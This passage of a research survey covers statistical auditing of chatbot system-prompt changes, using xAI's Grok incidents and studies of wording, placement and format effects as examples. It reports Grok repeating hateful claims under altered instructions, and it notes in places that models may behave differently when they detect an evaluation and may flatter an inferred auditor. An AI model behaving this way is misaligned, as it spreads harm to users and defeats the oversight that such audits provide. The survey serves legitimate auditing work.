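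$$\mu = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(y_{ji}), \qquad \mu' = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(y'_{ji})$$

The test statistic is the cosine similarity of $\mu$ and $\mu'$. A permutation test like the one described earlier shows how low this similarity could fall by chance. Here the auditor shuffles the answers to each question separately, so both sets always contain the same mix of questions.

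As with pooled refusal rates, averaging over questions lets shifts in opposite directions cancel, so a chatbot that moved right on economic questions and left on social ones could seem more stable than it was. Computing a similarity for each question and then averaging the similarities would reduce this problem without changing the shuffling.

### What the test detected and missed

Kröger and Barkett acted as the operator, adding a sentence to five plain system prompts to create biased versions. In the religious experiment, the sentence introduced one of 20 worldviews, from Catholic to Satanist. In the conspiracy experiment, it subtly biased the model towards one of 20 controversial political claims, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landing, and the questions never mentioned that claim. For a third experiment, they rewrote the published system prompt of xAI's Grok 4 from a conservative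 Christian viewpoint. In the control pairs, both batches used the same prompt, so any detection was a false alarm.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
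| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 control pairs, or 2.6%, which is consistent with the 5% threshold. Nine of the ten misses occurred in the religious experiment, although its prompts stated the bias openly. Some worldviews may make little difference, since a model in the role of an agnostic may answer much as it does by default. Some of the added sentences were also weak, such as one that only described the model as optimised for helping users who hold a certain belief.

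The high detection rate does not show that the test detects ideology. The list of controversies includes real events such as Bridgegate, the closure of traffic lanes in New Jersey as political retribution, and a prompt about that seems unlikely to give a model any particular ideology. Each conspiracy prompt also gave the model a new role, which may have changed its tone, and no control pair added a neutral role of similar length. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test is highly sensitive, citing Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. After an alarm, the auditor still has to read the answers or score them on a political scale.

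### Repeating the test over time

In these experiments, the instruction changed immediately from one batch to the next. A real audit would repeat the test regularly, so false alarms would accumulate. With one independent test a day at a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. Testing ten topics a day for a year would take 3,650 tests and produce about 180 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0014%, and the test would then miss many small changes.

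The auditor can instead confirm each alarm by comparing fresh answers with a second baseline batch kept in reserve. If nothing has changed, the chance that both tests raise an alarm is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%.

If the auditor uses the first day as the baseline for every comparison, one unusual batch on that day can cause false alarms for months. Comparing each day with the day before avoids this but can miss a slow drift in which no daily change is large enough to be significant.

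### What xAI changed in Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Users could inspect its system prompt, and in February 2025 X users found an instruction in it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the instruction after they complained.

In May, outsiders could not see the changed prompt, but its effect was obvious without a statistical test. According to a statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone modified the prompt without authorisation early on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then raised the largely unsupported claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. SpaceDaily's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes a user who asked how often HBO had changed its name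 and got a brief answer followed by comments on South Africa. xAI responded by publishing its system prompts on GitHub, but Kröger and Barkett note that the altered prompt never became public, so they could not use it in their experiments.

Two changes followed in July. Over the weekend of 4 July, according to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users then saw a shift to the right; in one answer, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Late on 7 July, a code update restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They were live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

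xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it blamed three of the old lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The statement gives no counts, so outsiders cannot judge how much each line contributed. Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, taking out only one of them changes nothing.

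The old instructions were not in the published prompt, so an auditor who relied on GitHub would probably have blamed the new line about politically incorrect claims. xAI's explanation may be incomplete too. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes an answer Grok gave in a thread over the weekend, which claimed that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and that critics link this to subversive content. This answer seems to predate the faulty update on Monday night. An earlier Grok answer on the subject criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. The edit to the published prompt could explain the difference, but two answers to different questions are weak evidence.

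### The same questions under successive prompts

According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, New York Times reporters compared Grok's answers under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. For each prompt, they asked Grok 41 political questions through its API. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

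One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it could not answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. A business version of Grok without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

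heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* also reports that Grok became more left-wing on social issues. The first update after the MechaHitler incident shifted its answers significantly to the left, but xAI reversed this within days. An audit that compared only May with mid-July would have missed this shift.

"More than half" of 41 questions means at least 21. If 21 answers moved right and the rest stayed the same, a coin-toss calculation like the one behind McNemar's test gives a p-value of about one in a million. If the other 20 moved left, the result is consistent with chance. Interpreting the summary figure therefore requires the number of leftward moves, as well as repeated answers to show which moves exceed run-to-run variation.

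Even so, this design is much more informative than comparing old posts, because every prompt is tested on the same questions. It isolates the effect of the published instructions if the model version and search access also stay the same, but it cannot reproduce the effect of instructions xAI never published.

### What else may have changed

The incident came days before the launch of Grok 4, according to Maginative (2025). A comparison of Grok's public answers from early and late July may therefore involve two models as well as several prompts. Musk posted that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI also planned to fix the model, which could change the answers while the published prompt stayed the same.

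Material from the web is another possible cause. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when a user asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When a user asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The earlier incident could therefore keep affecting Grok's answers through search results after xAI had removed the instructions that caused it. A new post by Musk could also shift the answers without any change to the model or the prompt.

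Operators can also change the filters that block or replace answers, or route requests to a different model. In October 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot would use models from other companies (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). An outsider who sees its answers change cannot assume that the same model wrote them all.

### Rerunning an archived prompt

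An auditor can separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model by testing every combination of the old and new versions. Suppose an operator changes both, and the chatbot's average answer moves from 40 to 52 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). The auditor reruns the questions on each combination and gets the following results.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 40 | 49 |
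| **New prompt** | 44 | 52 |

The new prompt moves the old model by 4 points and the new model by 3, so most of the 12-point change comes from the model. Writing $s(p,m)$ for the score with prompt $p$ on model $m$, the total splits into two parts:

$$s(p',m') - s(p,m) = \underbrace{s(p',m) - s(p,m)}_{\text{prompt, on the old model}} + \underbrace{s(p',m') - s(p',m)}_{\text{model, under the new prompt}}$$

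In this example, the split is $12 = 4 + 8$. Taking the model change first gives $12 = 9 + 3$. The two splits differ because the same instruction affects the two models by different amounts, so the auditor should publish all four scores.

To do this, the auditor needs the exact text of both prompts and a fixed version of each model. The auditor should switch off search or give the model saved search results so that it reads the same material every time. Alternating between the prompts on the same day also helps, because changes in the service then affect both equally. If the company has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can still measure the prompt's effect on the new one (3 points in the example), but this may differ from its effect at the time.

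If rerunning the archived prompt on the right model version doesn't reproduce the public chatbot's answers, then hidden instructions, retrieved posts or a filter probably contributed to those answers. The auditor needs answers saved at the time for this check, preferably with the conversations and search results that preceded them.

### One instruction among many

The prompts in short experiments are often much simpler than those in real products. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected system prompts from two public platforms for custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 "guardrails" per prompt. The term covers any instruction that a tester can mark as obeyed or broken, such as answering only in English, but not instructions such as being humorous.

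Mu and colleagues tested how well models follow several guardrails at once by adding between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain text under a certain condition, which a prepared user message then triggered. The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the rules did not conflict and no user tried to trick the model. If a pass requires the model to follow every rule, some of this decline would occur even if the model followed each rule as reliably as before. For example, a model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of 5 rules 59% of the time and all of 20 rules 12% of the time.

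An added line may have less effect in a prompt with many instructions than in one with few. It may also make the model follow an older instruction less reliably, so that answers change on a subject the new line doesn't cover. An auditor should test the whole prompt, because testing the new line alone would miss both effects.

Kröger and Barkett's third experiment used a realistically long prompt, but it did not test whether a small edit is detectable. The biased version contained one new line and four rewritten ones, all pushing towards conservative Christian views. The 37 detections also came from repeated tests of one pair of prompts, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on other edits.

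The unmodified prompt in this experiment already contained the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims that xAI had added in July. Kröger and Barkett call this prompt neutral, but it is neutral only in that they had not altered it. The test detects change rather than bias, so an audit that started with this prompt would have treated the effects of those lines as normal.

### Effects that fade or grow during a conversation

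A system prompt comes before the whole conversation and can lose influence as the user's messages and the model's answers accumulate after it. Li and colleagues called this "persona drift" in 2024, and found that the chat models of the time drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. An auditor who asks each question in a new chat therefore measures the instruction's influence when it may be strongest.

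In 504 of their benchmark's test cases, Mu and colleagues lengthened the conversation by placing 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, between the system prompt and the final request. Half of these cases spread the examples over several turns, and the other half put them in one message. Comparing the halves can show whether the model follows an instruction less reliably because of the number of turns or just because of the amount of text.

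An instruction's influence can also grow during a conversation. xAI said that in July the old lines made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Single-question tests could have missed much of this, because the harmful answers depended partly on what came before.

The auditor can measure such effects by sending the same user messages in the same order under both instructions and comparing the answers at each turn. If the difference in political position is 20 points at the first turn and 8 at the tenth, the instruction has lost more than half of its effect. However, the model's earlier answers will differ between the two conversations, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. An early answer can therefore prolong the instruction's effect even when the instruction itself has little direct influence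 on later answers.

To measure how much the instruction still directly affects later answers, the auditor has to insert the same earlier answers into both conversations. An API usually allows this, but a public chat page does not. Letting each conversation develop naturally measures the combined effect of the instruction and the earlier answers, which is closer to what users experience.

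## Separating the instruction's meaning from its length, wording and placement

A new instruction usually differs from the old one in length, wording or placement as well as in meaning. Each of these differences can change the model's answers, and so can the answer format the tester requests. To attribute a change to the instruction's meaning, the tester has to hold the other features constant or vary them deliberately and measure their effect.

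Three studies each varied one such feature. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared information about the user in the system prompt with similar information in the user's message. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) switched the chat template on and off. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked for political positions in several answer formats. The table compares these three studies with four from earlier sections.

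| Study | Length | Wording | Placement | Answer format | Sampling | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Not matched | One text per model | Fixed | Free text | One answer per request | By hand |
| Miehling and colleagues | Grows with the number of principles | Different statements, no paraphrases | Fixed | Yes or no | Most likely answer | Not needed |
| Bućan and colleagues | One placebo, on one model | One text per persona | Fixed | Five options | Ten answers, temperature 0.7 | Not needed |
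| Berczi and colleagues | Not matched | Four wordings of one instruction | Fixed | Free text | Mostly eight answers per question | Judge model |
| Neumann and colleagues | Not matched | Changes with placement | System prompt or user message | Descriptions and rankings | Temperature 0 | Sentiment classifier |
| Maczan | Template text only | Identical | Fixed | Free text | Ten answers, temperature 0.8 | Judge model, checked by hand |
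| Osman and colleagues | No instruction tested | Five multiple-choice wordings | Fixed | Multiple choice, reply or quote | Temperature 0 | Judge model for free text |

The wording column has the widest gap, because only Berczi and colleagues tried several wordings of the same alignment instruction, and only for one persona.

### Length and placebo instructions

The usual control for length is a placebo instruction, such as the apolitical persona that moved DeepSeek's answers about a tenth as far as the strongest political personas did. A placebo can rule out length as the main cause of a change, but it can't measure the effect of length alone because every text has content. A persona that values reflection may make answers more balanced, a passage about gardening may make them friendlier, and a string of random words may lead the model to ask what the user meant. A tester therefore needs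 several placebos to learn how much the effects of irrelevant texts differ.

A single placebo can undermine a conclusion, as an experiment on model activations shows. Maczan found a direction in the activations of three models that raised the rate of disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model" when added and lowered it when subtracted. The control, a random direction of the same size, had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered the disclaimer rate of Qwen 2.5 7B by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%, so that result is no evidence that the direction matters in Qwen. The 30-point rise from adding the direction is better evidence, since the random direction lowered the rate. One random direction per model is too few to show whether a 25-point change is unusual.

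Pairing an instruction with its opposite gives a tighter comparison because the two can have the same length, form and topic, as with "Refuse questions about medicine doses" and "Answer questions about medicine doses". A third text can mention the topic without saying what to do, for example "Some users ask about medicine doses". Suppose a model refuses 25% of dose questions under an irrelevant placebo, 35% under the neutral mention, 60% under the instruction to refuse and 20% under the instruction to answer. Mentioning the topic adds 10 points, and the instruction to refuse adds another 25. A tester who used only the irrelevant placebo would have attributed all 35 points to the instruction to refuse. Even the neutral mention has some meaning, because it may imply that the model should be careful.

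### Several wordings of the same instruction

To separate meaning from phrasing, the tester writes several paraphrases of each instruction, such as five of instruction A and five of instruction B, and measures the refusal rate for each paraphrase.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction A** | 52% | 60% | 48% | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| **Instruction B** | 30% | 44% | 26% | 38% | 32% | 34% |

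The means differ by 22 points. A tester who used only one wording of each instruction could have found a difference as small as 4 points (48% against 44%) or as large as 40 (66% against 26%), and could not have known whether that difference was typical.

Under each instruction, the five rates have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The standard error of the difference between the means is therefore $\sqrt{7.1^2/5 + 7.1^2/5} \approx 4.5$ points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 32 points. A permutation test also indicates that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Every rate under A is higher than every rate under B, and only 2 of the 252 ways to divide the ten wordings into two groups of five separate the rates this completely, so the p-value is 0.008. With three wordings per instruction, the p-value could not fall below 0.10, so the test needs at least four to reach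 the usual 0.05 threshold.

Some of the spread between paraphrases may be run-to-run variation. If each rate came from 50 independent answers, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the wordings might not differ in effect at all. With 1,000 answers per rate, sampling would produce only about 1.5 points, and nearly all of the spread would come from the wording.

### Why more samples cannot replace more paraphrases

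The full design has four levels. Each instruction has its own paraphrases, every paraphrase meets the same requests, and the model answers each combination several times. Let $Y_{mprs}$ be 1 if the model refuses request $r$ in sample $s$ under paraphrase $p$ of instruction $m$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Y_{mprs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \pi_{mp} + \rho_r + (\alpha\rho)_{mr} + (\pi\rho)_{mpr} + \varepsilon_{mprs}$$

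Here $\mu$ is the overall refusal rate, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the instruction's meaning, $\pi_{mp}$ the effect of a particular wording and $\rho_r$ the model's general tendency to refuse a request. The two terms in brackets allow the meaning and the wording to matter more for some requests than for others, and $\varepsilon$ is run-to-run variation. With $P$ paraphrases per instruction, $R$ requests and $K$ answers to each combination, the estimated difference $\hat\Delta$ between the instructions has variance

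$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\rho}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\pi\rho}^2}{PR} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{PRK}\right)$$

The term $\rho_r$ drops out because both instructions are tested on the same requests. The number of answers, $K$, appears only in the last term, so collecting more answers reduces only run-to-run variation. If $P$ is 1, the full variance between wordings remains no matter how many answers the tester collects.

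The table shows this applied to the example, assuming that each of the ten rates comes from 1,000 answers. For simplicity, the calculation treats answers as independent and omits the terms for particular requests.

| Paraphrases per instruction | Answers per paraphrase | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13.8 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 9.8 points |
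| 5 | 200 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8 points |

Collecting 100 times as many answers improves the estimate by 0.2 points, while spreading the original 1,000 answers over five wordings of the instruction halves the error. The only extra work is writing the wordings.

Using the same sentence frames for both instructions can reduce the error further. For example, the first paraphrases of A and B might both use the frame "Please … any question about doses", with "refuse" in one and "answer" in the other. If the frame itself makes the model cautious, it affects both. If the columns of the example are such pairs, the five differences are 22, 16, 22, 28 and 22 points, and the confidence interval narrows to about 17 to 27. The method works only when A and B are similar enough to fit the same sentences.

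Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turned the same idea into an index. They varied the request instead of an alignment instruction, using estimation questions about subjects such as travel, finance and health. Each question had 12 versions with different meanings, 10 paraphrases and 25 answers per prompt. The total variance of the answers splits into three shares that add up to 1:

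$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I])}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I[\mathrm{Var}_{p\mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])]}_{\text{articulation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{residual}} = 1$$

where $I$ is the intended meaning, $p$ the prompt and $v$ the answer, rescaled to have a variance of 1. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest Llama models and about 50% in the three larger models from the Llama and Gemma families. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, so a bigger model doesn't free a tester from writing paraphrases.

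In the refusal example, these formulas attribute 5% of the variation to meaning, 2% to wording and 93% to the remainder, which includes the differences between requests. Meaning's share is small despite a 22-point change in the refusal rate because each answer is either a refusal or not, and such labels vary a great deal whatever the instruction. A more useful measure here is meaning's share divided by the sum of the shares for meaning and wording, which Kunievsky and Evans call the meaningful variability share. It is 75% in this example.

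All of this relies on paraphrases that ask for the same thing. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, illustrate paraphrasing with two requests about an MRI scan. One asks for "a brief explanation" for a junior physician, while the other asks the model to walk a medical trainee through the scan. The second doesn't ask for brevity, so a longer answer would be correct and not a sign of instability. Kunievsky and Evans made their paraphrases by translating each question through several languages and back into English, then filtered them with GPT-4.1 and had people check that the meaning hadn't changed.

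A tester has to check that paraphrases have the same meaning before anyone looks at the model's answers. At one point, Kunievsky and Evans define two prompts as having the same intent if they reliably produce the same distribution of answers. A tester who selected paraphrases by that rule would discard the wordings that change the answers, so the measured effect of phrasing would be close to zero.

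### Rewording the request

Giving A and B the same requests keeps the wording of those requests from favouring either, but the result may hold only for that wording.

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) measured how much grammar alone affects a model's stance. They rewrote 239 policy statements in six ways. Four rewrites kept the meaning, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or by starting it with "It is … that", and two reversed it. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 30 answers per statement at temperature 0.8.

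In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, two wordings with the same meaning typically differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the rewrite, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points from run-to-run variation. Replacing a verb with a phrase, such as "request" with "make a request for", had the smallest effect. The "It is … that" form had the largest effect, perhaps because it suggests a contrast. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" can imply that they should not be able to request anything else.

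The larger models changed sides less often, but this comparison overstates their consistency. Huang and colleagues counted a change only when the model took a clear position on both versions of a statement. Gemma 3 12B did so for little more than half of the statements, and the 4B model for nearly all. The excluded statements are close to neutral, where a small shift is most likely to change the model's side. The variance figures for the two rewrites that reverse a statement's meaning are also hard to interpret. Unless the analyst first reverses the scores, a model adds variance even when it correctly changes its answer because a statement has gained a "not".

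Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, with three wordings of each direct question. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one wording produced the opposite position. The models answered each wording only once, at temperature 0.9, so some of these reversals may be due to random sampling. Across five prompting methods, positions stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations. This figure combines the effects of phrasing and substance, because one method added an argument for the other side and another changed the language.

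A small check of rewordings can mislead. With four answers per version and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of each rate is 25 points, so chance alone can produce a large difference between wordings. Requests that the model always refuses or always answers may hide a real effect of the wording. A better check uses requests with intermediate refusal rates and compares the change between wordings with the change between repeated runs of one wording.

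### System prompt or user message

Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians or socialists, and had them describe each of the 50 groups in 200 words. A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across the 50 user groups from the highest. They averaged these differences over the described groups and called the result bias. The table gives the bias when the system prompt stated the user's group minus the bias when the user's message stated it.

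| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller version | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.062 |
| Larger version | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.197 |

The paper describes bias as higher with system prompts in all models, although GPT-4o mini shows practically no difference. More seriously, the wording changed along with the placement. The text in the user's message was "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt identified the model's audience and also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". With the audience in the system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a socialist that centrists help to preserve economic inequality and told a nationalist that centrists lack courage. With "I am" in the user's message, it gave both much the same neutral description. The extra instruction could explain this contrast regardless of where it was placed.

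Testing both texts in both places would separate the two influences. The cause would be wording if the longer text produced slanted descriptions wherever it was placed, and placement if either text had more effect in the system prompt. The measure also needs a baseline, because even if the audience had no effect and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between the highest and lowest of 50 scores would average about 0.22.

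*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved an identical block of 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's message. Putting the rules in the user's message raised the share obeyed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for a smaller Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable difference. In four of the five models, placement mattered more than formatting. The system prompt was empty when the rules were in the user's message, so the comparison also includes any effect of having a system prompt at all. Keeping a short neutral line in the system prompt in both conditions would remove that effect.

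Speech models can also follow an instruction more closely when it is in the user's message. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), moving an instruction to speak sadly from the user's message to the system message reduced compliance by about 30% in GPT-4o, 50% in GPT-4o mini and 20% in Step-Audio 2 mini. The system prompt does not always have more influence, and a result from one position may not carry over to the other.

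The order of instructions within a message affects which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models a line from the user and a conflicting note from memory. When both were in the same message, models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of the decided replies, depending on the model and its reasoning mode. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23% to 63%. Moving an instruction to another message can therefore change its effect by adding a message boundary, even if the order of the text stays the same.

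*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows how to vary the phrasing of system and user instructions together. The experiment tested all 25 combinations of five phrasings for a system instruction and five others for a conflicting user instruction. However, the phrasings differ in meaning as well as wording. One claims that the system's configuration is locked and takes absolute priority, which gives the model a reason to obey.

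### Switching the chat template off

Maczan tested how the chat template, the code that joins the messages into one sequence, affects eight pairs of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct model, trained to follow instructions. The requests asked the models about themselves, for example what it feels like to be them.

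| | Disclaims inner experience or abilities | Claims experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The second and third rows use the same model and request, so the difference between them is the effect of the template. The template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of experience in all eight instruct models. Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers from the first row to the last, 24 points came with the training and 17 with the template. The split might differ if the template were added before the training, but the experiment did not include a base model with a template.

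If a tester sends the request as plain text under one instruction and through a chat interface under the other, the model's self-description could therefore change a lot without either instruction causing it. The same could happen when comparing two software packages, if one applies the chat template automatically and the other requires the tester to apply it. The effect was measured with ten self-referential requests on fairly small models, so it is weak evidence of how much templates affect refusals in a frontier model.

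### Multiple choice, replies and quotes

Osman and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked models for their position on each. Five multiple-choice questions offered the options support, oppose, neutral and not sure. In two other formats, the model replied directly to the politician or quoted the post with a comment, and Gemma 3 27B labelled the position the model had expressed.

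In 1,460 of 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice questions gave the same position. In those cases, the multiple-choice position matched the direct reply 59.8% of the time and the quoted comment 55.4% of the time, and all three agreed 48.9% of the time. The paper also reports 75.8% agreement for "the MCQ and quote prompts", but it has already given 55.4% for that pair, so the higher figure presumably compares the direct reply with the quoted comment. If so, the two free-text formats agreed with each other more often than either agreed with multiple choice.

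Errors by the judge model explain only part of the disagreement. People found its labels correct for 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 quotes. At those rates, formats that always agreed would still appear to agree about 89% and 80% of the time. Osman and colleagues also examined the 90 answers in 30 disagreements. Only three had wrong labels, while 22 expressed support or opposition so weakly that another reader might have called them neutral. The model refused five times, always in the multiple-choice format. In ten cases it responded to a side issue instead of the post's main claim.

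These results concern a model's position, but a test of instructions measures how that position changes. Suppose a model supports a policy in 70% of answers under instruction A and 50% under B when it picks an option, and in 55% and 35% when it writes freely. The position differs between formats, but changing the instruction shifts it by 20 points in both. If the free-text figures were instead 52% and 50%, the multiple-choice result would be a poor guide to what users see. Osman and colleagues tested only one set of conditions, so we can't tell from their figures which case is more common. Testing both instructions in both formats would show this.

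### When the instruction reveals the test

An instruction to refuse questions about doses has to mention doses. Any change in behaviour this mention causes is part of the instruction's effect, because users of a chatbot with that instruction would experience it too. Changes caused by wording that reveals the test or its expected result are artefacts, because that wording would not appear in the real product.

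Some prompts tell the model that it is in a study. The system prompt for one experiment in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) began "You are a participant in a decision-making study." Other prompts indicate what kind of answer is wanted. Neumann and colleagues (2025) used prompts with an instruction to stay true to an identity, which asks for answers that depend on identity. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in a stereotyped dialect and ranked the patients differently. This shows that the model can follow such an instruction, but not that it would treat a Black user this way without one.

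Two results from 2026 suggest that indirect clues also affect models' behaviour. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that describing the person asking was enough to change the models' political answers. Kocielnik and colleagues could predict sycophancy from a model's stated intentions only when it stated them in the same conversation, so asking about a behaviour first may influence it. Neither result measures what happens when an alignment instruction reveals that the model is being tested.

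A direct check is to add a sentence such as "This is an evaluation" to both instructions in half of the runs. If the model refuses 60% of requests under A and 40% under B without the sentence, and 75% and 55% with it, the sentence makes the model more cautious but leaves the 20-point difference between the instructions unchanged. If the rates with the sentence are 75% and 74%, an experiment that reveals its purpose would miss most of the instruction's effect. The check is limited because the model may already recognise the runs without the sentence as a test, for example because the requests seem artificial. Taking requests from real use reduces that risk.

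### A worked protocol

Suppose a pharmacy uses a system prompt to instruct its chatbot to refuse questions about medicine doses (instruction A), and wants to know what will happen if it instructs the chatbot to answer them instead (instruction B).

1. Before collecting answers, the tester chooses the main measure, here the difference in refusal rate on dose questions, and decides how to count partial help.
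2. The tester writes eight sentence frames and fits both instructions into each, with nearly equal numbers of tokens. Two people who have not seen any answers confirm that all eight versions of A ask for the same behaviour, and likewise for B.
3. The tester adds four placebos. Two are about something else, and two mention dose questions without saying how to treat them.
4. The request list contains 50 dose questions, 50 borderline questions, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and 50 unrelated ones. All come from real conversations, with personal details removed.
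5. The model answers every request three times under each of the 16 instructions, the four placebos and no instruction. That makes 9,450 answers. Each starts a new conversation, with the model version, settings and chat template fixed and the conditions in random order.
6. To check placement, the tester repeats two of the frames with the instruction in the user's message and the rest of the system prompt unchanged, which takes another 1,800 answers.
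7. A judge model labels each answer without seeing the instruction. People relabel a random sample from every condition.

The unit of analysis is the sentence frame. Suppose the refusal rate on dose questions is higher under A in all eight frames, by 18, 25, 21, 12, 30, 23, 19 and 28 percentage points. The mean difference is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 27. All eight differences point the same way in only 2 of the 256 possible combinations of signs, so a coin-toss calculation like the one behind McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008. With five frames, the p-value could not have been below 0.06.

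The other conditions help explain the 22 points. Suppose the irrelevant placebos change the refusal rate by 1 and −2 points compared with no instruction, and the neutral mentions raise it by 6 and 9. Length then matters little, but naming the topic makes the model more cautious. If the first two frames give differences of 11 and 16 points in the placement check, instead of 18 and 25, changing the instruction has less effect when it is in the user's message. A difference of half a point on unrelated questions would suggest that the new instruction has few side effects.

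The report should give the refusal rate for every frame and every group of requests, since the average hides how misleading a single wording could have been. It should also give the numbers of requests, answers, failed calls and switches in each direction, the run-to-run variation, and the judge's error rate under each instruction. It should identify any measure or exclusion that the tester chose after seeing the answers.

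To repeat the test, other researchers need the exact texts, including the spacing, as well as the final token sequence, the model version, the settings and the dates. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* sets a good example by reproducing its system prompts word for word and disclosing that an earlier version lacked some spaces and omitted a 50% probability stated in the later one.
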